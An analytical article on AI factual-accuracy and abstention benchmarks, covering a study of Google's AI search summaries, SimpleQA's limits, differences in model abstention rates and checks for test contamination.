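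For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the same benchmark's questions correctly without search in the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues. The gap probably understates the benefit of search, since The Decoder believes Google was using a smaller version of Gemini 3 for its summaries.

Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the right answers. The share of right answers without full support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that the share of summaries that were both right and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. More answers were right after the upgrade, but a user who checked the links would have found confirmation less often.

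Google's AI sometimes gave wrong answers even when its search had found the right page. Asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it identified the website that lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but then claimed there was no record of his induction. It also said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, drawing on sources that included a Facebook post and a Wikipedia page with conflicting dates. Abstaining or giving both dates would have been better.

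Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, which also makes mistakes. Google called the study flawed because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. SimpleQA also overstates the error rate for everyday questions, since its developers kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong.

### Why the rates differ

Google may have found a better way to train models to abstain, but these comparisons can't establish that. Argon and Astra differ in their pretraining text, example answers, rewards and probably size, and the companies disclose little about any of these. A 36-point gap between two models could come from a penalty for wrong answers in training, more examples of abstention, or both.

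Accuracy stayed nearly the same from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, so the newer model had probably learned about as many of the facts in the test. The main change was in how it responded to the questions it didn't answer correctly, which makes post-training a more likely cause than pretraining. The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training Google changed.

There is strong evidence against one possible explanation, that many models memorised answers because developers trained them on the test itself. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, so a model that had memorised answers would score higher on the public ones. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score between the two sets was only 0.2 points, and the scores were almost perfectly correlated. Developers could still have trained models on similar questions, which would improve results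 on both sets.

The rates also don't show which model is better at judging its own answers. On the first version of the test, leaving aside partly right answers, Argon answered about 57% of the questions and got 13% of those wrong, while Astra answered about 82% and got 23% of those wrong. A fair comparison would withhold Astra's least certain answers until it also answered 57%, as Zhang and colleagues did with open models. Astra got 63% of all the questions right, so with a good enough confidence estimate, its error rate could then be as low as Argon's or lower.

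A listed rate also does not always come from a single model. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that another model answered some of its questions. The rate also depends on the prompt. In the *Nature* experiment, changing the instructions shifted GPT-5-mini's abstention rate by more than the gap between most of the models in these rankings.
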